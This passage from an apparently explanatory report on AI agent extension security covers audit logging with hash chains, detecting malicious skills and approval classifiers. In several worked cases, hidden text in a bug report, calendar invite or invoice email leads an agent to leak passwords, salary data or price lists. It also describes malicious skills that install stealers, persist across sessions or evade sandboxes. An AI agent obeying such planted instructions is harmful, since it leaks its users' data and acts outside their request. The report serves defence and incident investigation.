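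Planning can make enforcement less disruptive without loosening the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that takes the rules into account when it chooses actions. Prudentia completed more tasks and needed less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same rules but didn't use them in planning.

### What labels can't prevent

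Labels don't protect against a malicious MCP server that misuses the data it receives, as postmark-mcp did. Jiang and colleagues exclude compromised servers from their claims, and Ntousakis assumes that tools behave honestly.

Malicious tool descriptions are another gap, because Fides treats descriptions as trusted. SPA has an optional mode that hides tool descriptions from the planning model. In this mode, SPA first works out which abilities the request needs and then looks for installed tools that provide them, but it often fails to find a match.

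Even with an honest server, untrusted text can distort a result without changing any action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions for the second model to return an empty summary. An invoice could similarly cause that model to report the wrong total. Fides also allows small leaks through the agent's choice of actions, because full noninterference would block too much useful work.

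The hardest case for the finance team is still a false invoice from an approved supplier for an amount below the limit. Every label check passes because the account number comes from the supplier register and the user asked for the payment. If a fraudster persuades a manager to add a fake supplier to the register, the system will treat that supplier's account number as trusted too.

The team could require the amount to be trusted as well, but then someone would have to enter or approve it for every payment. Matching each invoice to a purchase order in a system the extension can't edit would catch bills for things nobody ordered. It wouldn't catch a bill for an order that never arrived, unless someone at the warehouse also records deliveries.

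## Keeping a log that traces actions to an extension

When a harmful action gets past enforcement, the team has to work out what happened and make sure it has stopped. To do this, the team needs a log that lets it answer the same four questions Bouzoukas asks of marketplaces: what ran, what access it had, what it changed or sent, and when it was stopped.

Most organizations probably can't reliably trace their agents' actions. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace those actions to a responsible person in all of their environments. The rest may have plenty of logs. The usual problem is that nobody can connect a call to a task a person approved, even though the call had a valid password and passed every check.

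*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report whose hidden instructions lead OpenClaw to send out a developer's cloud passwords and delete the project's history. The logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate. To explain them, an investigator would need a record that connects them to the bug report.

### What each record needs

| Field | Use in an investigation |
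|---|---|
| Time | Put the actions in order |
| Correlation identifier | Find all the records that belong to one request |
| User and request | Compare what the person asked for with what the agent did |
| Extension and version hash | Identify the exact code or instructions |
| Tool and arguments | Find out what the agent tried to do, and to what |
| Permission relied on | Find the part of the grant that allowed the action |
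| Decision | Check whether a control allowed or refused the call, and under which rule |
| Result hash | Confirm that a saved copy of the result is the one the agent received |

The log has to record the permission that was in force when the extension acted. If the team narrows that permission after an incident and the log only points to the current version, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the extension broke the rules.

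The NSA recommends logging calls to both the model and tools, including the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. It also recommends sending these logs to the system an organization's security staff already use to look for attacks, and keeping an inventory of all installed MCP software and its versions.

The log should also include refused calls, since they may be the first sign of an attack. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary to an outside address. The system refuses both the salary lookup and the email because the user's request covered only reading the calendar. It then records the rule it applied and the untrusted text that influenced the refused calls.

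A log of tool calls doesn't show when an extension was stopped, because withdrawing a grant isn't a tool call. The team should separately log every installation, update, approval and withdrawal. A refused call after a withdrawal is good evidence that the withdrawal worked. If a call succeeds, another copy of the extension is still running or someone has its password.

### Tracing a misdirected attachment

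Suppose an employee named Reyes asks the agent to file a new invoice from Acme. The invoice extension makes three calls:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:02 | 09:14:05 | 09:14:09 |
| Correlation identifier | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| User and request | Reyes: "File the new invoice from Acme" | Same | Same |
| Extension and version hash | Invoice extension, 9c41… | Same | Same |
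| Tool | `read_message` | `save_attachment` | `send_mail` |
| Arguments | Message 5512 | Message 5512, shared directory | To accounts@acme-billing.example, with the attachment from message 5498 |
| Permission relied on | Read the invoice folder | Write to the shared directory | Send through the mail provider |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Result hash | 41d0… | b7e2… | 0c9f… |

A week later another supplier, Bolt, complains that a stranger has its confidential price list. Bolt had sent the list to the finance team in message 5498. The team can trace the leak in five steps:

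1. It searches the log for message 5498 and finds record 3, which gives the extension, the time and the recipient.
2. It compares the version hash with the one it approved. They match, so nobody secretly updated the extension.
3. It checks the permission. The grant allowed mail to any recipient, so the extension stayed within it, and the team needs to restrict recipients.
4. It uses the correlation identifier to find the other two records. Reyes asked only for an invoice to be filed, so the email wasn't part of the request.
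5. It opens the saved result of the first call and checks it against the hash. The message includes hidden text telling the agent to send Bolt's prices to the address in record 3.

The address appears in the message but not in Reyes's request, which is strong evidence that the message prompted the email. However, a malicious extension could have added the hidden text to the result. The team can check for this by comparing the saved result with the mail provider's copy of message 5512.

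If the log had contained only times and tool names, the team would have known little more than that the agent sent an email at 09:14. Even the full records would not have shown a recipient that the server added after receiving the call, as postmark-mcp did.

### Where to record

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the conversation, the skills loaded and every tool call | What an extension's code does without a tool call |
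| Gateway | Calls from many hosts, with their arguments and decisions | The user's request, unless the host passes it on, and the agent's built-in tools |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and addresses contacted | The reason for an action and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Remote service | What happened in the account, such as an email's actual recipients | Which extension acted, if several share a password |

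The host has the most context, but its records are only as trustworthy as the host, and an in-process plugin may be able to change them. The operating system's records are harder for an extension to change, but they identify a process, not an extension. The team can match processes to extensions by running each MCP server as a separate process and recording which process belongs to which server. This doesn't work for an in-process plugin, because it shares the host's process.

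Remote services often can't identify the person behind a request. Surapani and colleagues examined a typical MCP server that uses OAuth, a standard way to give software access to an account, and found that the access token doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform can attribute every call to the agent's service role, but not to a person. For the invoice extension, the team could create a mail password that only the extension uses. The provider's record would then identify the extension, and the host's record would identify Reyes.

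Starting with the host or the gateway makes sense because their records include the arguments. The team can add operating-system records for local servers whose code it doesn't trust. It should also find out in advance how long each remote service keeps its records.

### Joining the records

Records from different places are hard to combine unless they share a correlation identifier. Matching them by time alone fails when clocks disagree or the agent does several things at once.

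The Model Context Protocol project puts its standard identifier in a message's `_meta` field, under the name `traceparent`. The value includes one identifier for the whole trace and another for the current step. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that this works for both local and remote servers because the identifier is in the message rather than in a web header. Docker's agent software uses the identifier to join client and server records into one trace, according to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026).

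A malicious server can leave the identifier out of its own records or enter a false one, so the team should start from the host's or gateway's records and treat the server's as additional evidence.

An identifier that covers one request isn't always enough. The NSA wants logs to follow actions across sessions. If an agent saves an account number in one session and pays into that account in a later one, the two actions have different identifiers. To link them, the saved data would need to include the identifier of the record it came from.

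OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard that MCP's developers recommend, defines common names for the log's fields. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* reference page listed names for the method, the protocol version and the resource, all still in development. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository for generative AI. Until the names are final, products can use different ones. OpenObserve notes that the convention defines `gen_ai.tool.name` but not `mcp.tool.name`, so a search for one would miss records that use the other.

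The default settings may also leave out the most useful information. OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI models records the text of prompts and replies only if a developer turns this on (Greptime, 2026). The model's reply contains the arguments of its tool calls, so a default trace might not include the recipient in record 3.

Developers mostly use tracing to find faults and slow steps, and many tracing systems save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but it may leave out the request that an investigator needs to see. A team that builds its audit log on OpenTelemetry should turn sampling off for tool calls. It will probably also need to add its own fields for the grant and the version hash.

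### Why skills are harder to attribute

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarizes a Noma Security white paper on the difference between MCP servers and skills. When an agent calls an MCP tool, defenders can record the parameters and response and match them to a known function. When an agent loads a skill, they can record that the skill was loaded, but it then takes effect inside the model's reasoning. Defenders may easily see that the agent later sent an email or deleted a file, but they can only guess which instruction led to it.

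Suppose the finance team uses a skill for invoices instead of an MCP server, and the agent has also loaded a skill for meeting notes. The agent then emails Bolt's price list using its own mail tool. The log entry for that call lists the mail tool but neither skill. Either skill or the Acme message could have prompted the email, or the model might have made a mistake.

The team can narrow down which skill led to an action by logging the hash of every skill file the agent reads and attaching the list of hashes to each later call. It should do the same for web pages that a skill tells the agent to read, since the skill's hash doesn't cover them. Running each skill in a separate agent narrows it down further, since only one skill could then have been involved, but it means more agents to manage and makes tasks that need two skills awkward.

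The team could also repeat the request in a sandbox with fake email, ten times with the skill and ten times without. A single repeat would prove little because a model can respond differently each time. If the agent sent the price list in eight of the runs with the skill and in none of the runs without it, the skill would almost certainly be contributing. However, the provider may have updated the model since the incident.

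Some models write out their reasoning, which might mention the skill. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves this text out of its log because the text's form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. A model's explanation of its own behavior can also be wrong, so the text might give an investigator a lead but isn't reliable enough to establish whether the skill led to the action.

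### Making changes to the log detectable

An attacker who gains control of a computer will often want to change its logs. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous hash in each new one. If r(i) is the i-th record and H is a hash function, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Suppose an attacker changes record 1 in the example to hide that the agent read message 5512. The hash of the altered record no longer matches the stored h(1). If the attacker replaces h(1) as well, the stored h(2) no longer matches, because it was calculated using the original h(1).

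A chain on its own has two weaknesses. The formula contains no secret, so an attacker who can write to the whole file can change record 1 and recalculate every later hash. The attacker can also delete record 3 and its hash, which leaves a valid chain of two records with no sign that a third existed.

Keeping a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't change it solves both problems. If another computer holds h(3), the team will notice when the log ends at h(2) or when the recalculated h(3) is different. The copy protects only the records made before it. If the host sends out a hash every hour, an attacker can rewrite up to an hour of the log without anyone noticing.

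Secret keys can protect earlier records even after an attacker takes over the machine. The machine uses its current key to calculate a code for each record. It then computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function and erases the old key:

k(i+1) = H(k(i))

An attacker who breaks in after record 500 finds only the key k(501) and can't compute k(500) from it. An auditor who has kept the first key can recalculate the others and check every code. The attacker can therefore forge new records but can't change the first 500 without detection. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity in 1997. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also stops the attacker from reading the earlier entries.

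Deleting the end of the log can still go unnoticed if the auditor doesn't know how many records to expect. The machine could send the auditor its record count every minute, and the auditor could treat a missing message as an alarm.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues published a design in September 2026 that applies these methods to agents. Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call and writes a record with eight parts:

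- the action the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results the agent used, with hashes
- the hashes of the agent, its tools and its skills
- any other agent that delegated the task

Logging the proposed action separately from the command that ran can help locate a fault. If the model proposed saving a file in the shared directory and the command wrote it elsewhere, the problem lies in the software between them.

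The records form a hash chain, and the system also groups them into batches, normally of 100. It combines the hashes in each batch in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets someone prove that a record belongs to a batch with about seven hashes instead of all 100. The system chains the batches too. If M(t) is the final hash of batch t, then

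R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It then publishes R(t) on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone who receives a record and its proof can check them without trusting the company that runs the agent.

In tests with simulated agent activity, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. About one record in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch. Both delays are negligible compared with a model's response time.

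The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten different positions:

| Tampering detected (%) | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete a record | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap two records | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Present a different but consistent log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions at only one position, the last record, for the reason given above.

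The bottom row matters most for a compromised machine. In the first three tests, the attacker changed a record without recalculating the later hashes. A competent attacker with control of the file would recalculate them, producing an altered but consistent log. The system detected this kind of change only when it could compare the log with a published hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 100,000 records costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Few teams need a blockchain, though. For internal audits, the researchers think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that can't be overwritten. Two companies that agree in advance on an outside auditor or timestamp service can use that instead. A blockchain is useful when companies get into a dispute without having agreed on anyone to trust.

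The structured fields may help investigators more than the cryptography does. When the researchers searched a plain log for the check on a destructive command, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct record. The comparison is biased toward their system, because they invented the incidents and chose the queries, and the plain log was much cruder than a commercial product.

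### False and missing records

A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed a record since the system wrote it, but not that the record was true. If a server reports that it saved a file when it didn't, the chain will protect that false report like any other record.

Approvals have a similar limit. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed an approval, which cryptography can provide, from proof that the person understood and intended the result. If Reyes signs an approval to "process Acme's message", the signature doesn't prove that Reyes meant to send Bolt's prices to a stranger.

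A hash chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, no record of it enters the chain, and every hash is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system doesn't guarantee completeness. They suggest making the recorder harder to bypass by running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they haven't built this.

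A team can find some gaps in the log by comparing independent records. If the operating system's log shows a connection to the mail provider at 09:20, but no tool call was recorded near that time, the team needs to explain it. The connection might be a routine check for new mail, or the extension might be sending mail on its own. The team can also test the log by having the extension file a dummy invoice each week and checking that every expected record appears.

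### Privacy and retention

A log detailed enough for an investigation also contains information worth stealing. The three example records show who the company's suppliers are and who works on their invoices, and the saved results contain whole emails. Surapani and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive arguments, encrypting selected fields and limiting who can read the log.

A log that stores only hashes of sensitive values can still reveal them. Someone who knows that a hash represents an invoice total under $100,000 can calculate the hash of every possible amount, about ten million of them, and find the match in seconds. Combining each total with a secret random value before hashing it prevents this.

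Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event's content and store it outside the chain. The chained record holds a hash of the content and basic details such as the tool name and time. Each event has its own key, so a company can give an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

This also lets the team delete content without breaking the chain, because destroying the key makes the content unreadable while its hash stays in place. But the system derives each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master key, so anyone who still has either of those can recreate the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data-protection law, partly because the remaining details may still identify someone.

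The retention period should depend on how long it takes to discover harm. In Bouzoukas's scenario the supplier calls after a week, but a fraudulent payment might go unnoticed until the annual accounts. The finance team could keep the small chained records for two years and the encrypted emails for 90 days. After 90 days, the team could still tell which extension acted and what that extension was allowed to do, but could no longer read the message that caused the problem.

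### Legal duties

The EU AI Act's logging duty applies only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not a particular design, so a company could comply without a hash chain.

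Most invoice agents probably fall outside this duty. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Even in those fields, a system that only performs a narrow procedural task can be exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants would very likely count as high-risk.

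The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

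Data-protection law already applies to any log that contains personal data. The company needs a legal basis for keeping the data and must be able to answer people who ask what it holds about them.

### Records that marketplaces could keep

A company's own log can't establish who published an extension or who else has installed it. In Tech Policy Press, Bouzoukas proposes minimum duties for marketplaces to fill this gap. A marketplace would have to:

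- verify each publisher and track every version
- disclose in plain language what an extension can access
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what ran and what it changed
- be able to disable an extension quickly, so that it actually stops running
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the people affected

Marketplaces would also publish the share of extensions with a verified publisher and clear disclosures, and the typical time needed to disable and remove a harmful extension. Because companies can manipulate such figures, Bouzoukas wants independent reviewers to check a sample of cases against the underlying records. Governments could make these duties a condition of their own purchases without passing new laws.

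Bouzoukas's demand that a marketplace be able to answer all four questions from its own records is the hardest to meet. A marketplace that only distributes files has no information about what an extension does on a customer's computer. The host would have to report every action to the marketplace, which would then hold a record of many companies' private business.

Splitting the records would avoid most of that risk. The marketplace could keep the publisher's identity, version hashes, declared access and the time of any removal, while the customer kept the record of actions. In the example, the finance team would look up hash 9c41 at the marketplace to find the publisher, and the marketplace could warn everyone else who had installed that version. The customer's host would still have to confirm that the extension had stopped.

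## Detecting malicious extensions before and after installation

In the example of the leaked price list, the finance team began to investigate only because a supplier complained. A team can look for malicious extensions earlier, in three ways:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files before installation | Suspicious commands, hidden instructions, known malware | Content that the extension fetches later, and the code of a remote server |
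| Run the extension in an isolated environment | Files it opens, programs it starts, addresses it contacts | Behavior that the test doesn't trigger |
| Search production logs for unusual activity | Actions on real data and real accounts | Harm that resembles normal work, and anything the log leaves out |

All three controls rely on detection, so each can flag harmless extensions and miss malicious ones. Much of the recent evidence concerns skills, which researchers can download in bulk from public marketplaces.

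### Reading the files

File scanners search for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it, or use a language model to check whether the text and code look malicious. Many do both. Detection is difficult because legitimate skills also download programs, read access keys and contact outside services.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. One configuration caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones (23%). Another flagged only 82 harmless skills (2%) but caught just 28.7% of the malicious ones. A high detection rate means little by itself, since one tool, designed to detect hidden instructions in prompts, flagged every skill, malicious or harmless.

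The results also depend heavily on the test. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) all tested the same open-source scanner from Cisco that Guo and colleagues did, with somewhat different settings:

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
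|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 98.6% | 2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | 36% | 10% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Settings explain some of the spread. Truong-Le and colleagues, for example, counted any single alert as a detection. The choice of skills probably explains more. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published, 81% of them from two accounts. VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines, caught 88% of these real skills but only 22% of the full set, which covers many more kinds of attack. A scanner that recognizes one large campaign can therefore score highly in a test and still miss most other attacks.

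Scanners often disagree, and even several together can miss extensions that merit review. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, uses three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.69% of 67,453 skills were flagged by all three, and that 82% of the skills flagged by any scanner were flagged by just one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the same three kinds of scanner with the judgment of two reviewers, who decided which of 180 skills deserved a closer look, a broader category than malicious. The best scanner flagged about 61% of the skills they chose, and the worst about 22%. The reviewers also chose roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

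ClawHub could send a skill to a reviewer whenever any one of the three scanners flags it, but it would then have to review 39% of the skills that all three cover. If it required all three to agree, it would miss almost everything.

Attackers can also adapt to scanners, and most of the malicious skills that Ji and colleagues repackaged passed the file scanners they tested.

### Running the extension and watching it

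Researchers have long tested extensions by running them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 48,332 browser extensions in 2014 and 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Agent skills are harder to test this way, because nothing happens until an agent reads the instructions and decides to follow them.

Ji and colleagues built a system called SkillDetonate that runs each skill with a real agent in a sandbox:

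1. The agent loads the skill and follows its instructions.
2. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as a private key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker instead of the contents.
3. SkillDetonate records system calls and uses them to track the marked data. If a program reads marked data and then writes a file, that file counts as marked too, even if the program encrypted the data first.
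4. SkillDetonate reports the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an unapproved address. It does the same if the skill writes outside approved directories or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The markers also make it possible to track data through the language model. The agent never receives the real key, so if it later sends the marker somewhere, the data must have come from the protected file. When Ji and colleagues turned this tracking off, the false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because some harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network.

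SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the synthetic attacks in one benchmark. To test it on real attacks, Ji and colleagues used the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues had collected. They could run 622 of these in their sandbox, and SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of those. If the other 81 count as misses, the rate falls to about 77%. Most of the collection comes from two accounts, so even the lower rate is weak evidence of how well SkillDetonate would detect skills from other attackers.

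In most of the attacks that sandbox testing missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. A cautious model is therefore a poor choice for testing, because its refusal hides an attack that might work on a customer's less cautious agent. Other attacks failed because they needed a server or account that the sandbox didn't have, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. A malicious skill could also check whether it is running in a sandbox and do nothing harmful until it is running outside one.

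The 2% false positive rate is the weakest of these numbers. It comes from three false alarms in 150 samples, made up of three versions each of 50 harmless skills. The true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 6%, and the benchmark's harmless skills may be easier to recognize as harmless than those in a marketplace. Pandey and colleagues found signs of network access in 31% of 6,309 marketplace skills and signs of access to passwords or keys in 13%.

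Truong-Le and colleagues had a higher false positive rate with a similar approach. Their system combines a file scan, a sandbox run and a review by language models. It caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones (8%). Nobody had independently checked most of the skills labelled harmless in their collection, so a few of those five may have been malicious.

The experiment gives good evidence that running a skill in a sandbox helps language models detect whether it is malicious. With only the skill's files, the models caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. When they also received the record of the sandbox run, they caught 63 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones.

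### Why counts of malicious skills differ

The value of an alarm depends on how many extensions are malicious in the first place, and published counts disagree widely.

The best-known count of malicious skills comes from Koi (2026), the company that found postmark-mcp. In early February 2026 it audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and asked users to install a "prerequisite" that was Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

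At about the same time, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills in a slightly larger collection, almost all of it from ClawHub. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two other marketplaces and confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* reports over 3,000 malicious skills among 900,000 from popular repositories.

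| Count | Malicious | Examined | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Security vendor |
| Koi, mid-February | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 7.7% | Security vendor |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% | Security vendor (Snyk) |
| ESET | Over 3,000 | 900,000 | About 0.33% | Security vendor |
| Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 | 0.31% | ClawHub's operator and NVIDIA |
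| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% | Mostly university researchers |

The ClawHavoc campaign accounts for most of the gap. Without its skills, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, similar to the lowest three rates. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute 54% of their confirmed cases to one actor. A marketplace's rate can therefore change greatly within a week, depending on whether someone is flooding it with malicious skills.

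The reported rates also depend on how each study defines malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed by hand, and they didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills, close to Koi's rate. ESET put another 25,000 skills in a separate "suspicious" category. It may also have counted some skills more than once, since updates to existing skills made up 28% of its earlier scan of 60,000.

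Liu and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They ran only the 4,287 skills that a file scan had flagged, for at most 60 seconds each. They then reviewed a sample of the skills that passed, and 93% contained triggers that hadn't activated in time.

Koi, Snyk and ESET sell security products, so they benefit from high counts. The academic study has two lead authors, one of whom works at Quantstamp, a security company. The OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, benefits from low counts. Its 206 cases are the marketplace's own automated verdicts, and Koc and colleagues don't offer them as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. ESET and the foundation arrive at nearly the same rate despite their opposing interests, which is somewhat reassuring, although they examined different collections and neither has published a human check of its verdicts.

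### How many alarms are real

In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out that when attacks are rare, even an accurate intrusion detector produces mostly false alarms. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

SkillDetonate's results give d = 87% and f = 2%. The answer then depends almost entirely on which count of malicious skills applies:

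| | 10,000 skills at ESET's rate (1 in 300) | Koi's first audit (341 in 2,857) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 33 | 341 |
| Caught | 29 | 297 |
| Missed | 4 | 44 |
| False alarms | 199 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 13% | About 85% |

The same detector is right about one alarm in eight in an ordinary month and about six in seven during a campaign like ClawHavoc.

At ESET's rate, reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more malicious skills. If SkillDetonate caught every malicious skill, the share of its alarms that were real would rise only from 13% to 14%. If it instead halved its false positive rate to 1%, the share would rise to 23%. For the scanner that caught 98.4% of malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, only about one in 70 alarms would be real, because it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills.

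The chance that a skill is malicious despite a clean result also depends on how common malicious skills are. If 1 in 300 skills is malicious, one that passes SkillDetonate has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being malicious. In the marketplace that Koi audited, where malicious skills were more common, the chance would be about 1 in 57.

These numbers matter more to a marketplace than to the finance team. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, a marketplace would spend 76 hours on the 228 alarms from 10,000 skills. But a team that installs ten skills a year would get a false alarm only about once every five years, so it can reject any skill that raises an alarm unless it badly needs that skill.

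A marketplace can reduce the work of reviewing skills by testing them in stages. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a file scan narrowed down 98,380 skills, and human reviewers had to examine only the 762 that then did something suspicious in the sandbox. Of those 762, 21% turned out to be malicious, compared with 3.7% of the skills the scan had flagged and 0.16% of all the skills. However, a malicious skill with nothing suspicious in its files never reaches the sandbox.

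Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by running all 6,309 of their skills, regardless of how the files looked. About one in twenty were judged malicious or suspicious. Reviewers then read 140 of the cleared skills in full and found no threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of cleared skills contain one. But testing every skill is slow. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so one machine would need nearly 18 days to test 10,000.

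### Unusual activity in production

The team has to examine what the extension does in daily use to find problems that begin after installation, such as a malicious update, replaced content at a linked address or a hostile email.

A production detector can apply fixed rules or compare current activity with past activity. It might raise an alarm when the invoice extension emails a new recipient, contacts a new address or reads 500 messages in an hour instead of the usual 20. ClawHavoc would have been fairly easy to detect, because an invoice tool has no reason to install and start another program.

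Theft through a permitted service, as in the postmark-mcp and Cowork cases, is much harder to detect. A baseline can also hide an attack. If an extension has copied every email to its author since installation, the baseline includes the extra recipient.

The detection rates from Guo, Truong-Le, Ji and their colleagues all come from tests before installation, so they don't show how well a production detector would work. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in production, because the detector classifies individual actions instead of whole extensions, and a much smaller share of actions are harmful. Suppose 10 of a million logged actions are harmful. A detector with SkillDetonate's rates would catch about 9 of them and raise 20,000 false alarms. For even half of its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

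A team can get closer to that rate with narrow rules about things that should never happen. For example, the team could put a fake access key in the shared directory as a decoy and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. Normal invoice work never uses the key, so an attempt would almost certainly mean someone had stolen it. But a thief who copies only invoices would not trigger the alarm.

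### From the action to the shutdown

Even a correct alarm comes after the action. Suppose the invoice extension starts sending invoices to its author at 9:00, ten a minute, and finishes all 600 by 10:00:

| Time | Event | Invoices already sent |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The extension sends the first invoice | 1 |
| 9:05 | The log records reach the detector | 50 |
| 9:15 | The detector raises an alarm | 150 |
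| 10:30 | An analyst opens the alarm | 600 |
| 10:45 | The team withdraws the grant | 600 |

The detector worked well here but protected no data, because most of the delay was spent waiting for an analyst. If the alarm had suspended the extension automatically, 450 invoices would have stayed private, but every false alarm would also have caused an interruption for the team.

An alarm can't recall data that has already left, so for confidential data even a fast alarm only limits how much more leaks.

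Removing the extension may not end the attack. One skill that Guo and colleagues collected added a startup command to the agent's settings, so every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Whoever removes the extension therefore also has to check the agent's settings, look for programs that are still running, and replace every password the extension could have read.

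Marketplaces take much longer to respond than the hour in this example. Secure Blink (2026) dates the first ClawHavoc uploads to January 27 and the end of Koi's audit to February 1 or 2, so the earliest skills were available for about five days before anyone had a full list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills, and users could still install 8 of them when the report came out. Liu and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills they had confirmed, and the marketplaces removed 147 within 30 days.

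A delay before installation does much less harm than one afterward, because the extension can't access any data yet. The finance team could wait a week before installing any new skill or version, except for urgent security fixes. A week would have been long enough for Koi to identify the first ClawHavoc skills. It might not have helped against the copied skills that Zenity Labs found, which stayed harmless for much longer.

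## Approval prompts and classifiers that block tool calls

An alarm can't stop an email that has already been sent, so many hosts have a person or a second model judge tool calls before they run. Unlike a check against a grant, this judgment can be wrong. But it can stop an action that the grant allows and the user never asked for.

Most of the published evidence concerns Claude Code, which used to ask the user before running most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode in which a classifier decides instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in August, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

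### What the person or model has to go on

People often have very little information when they respond to an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts in different products. ChatGPT Actions requests approval without giving any context, while Claude Code shows the raw command by default. Some other products also explain the risk.

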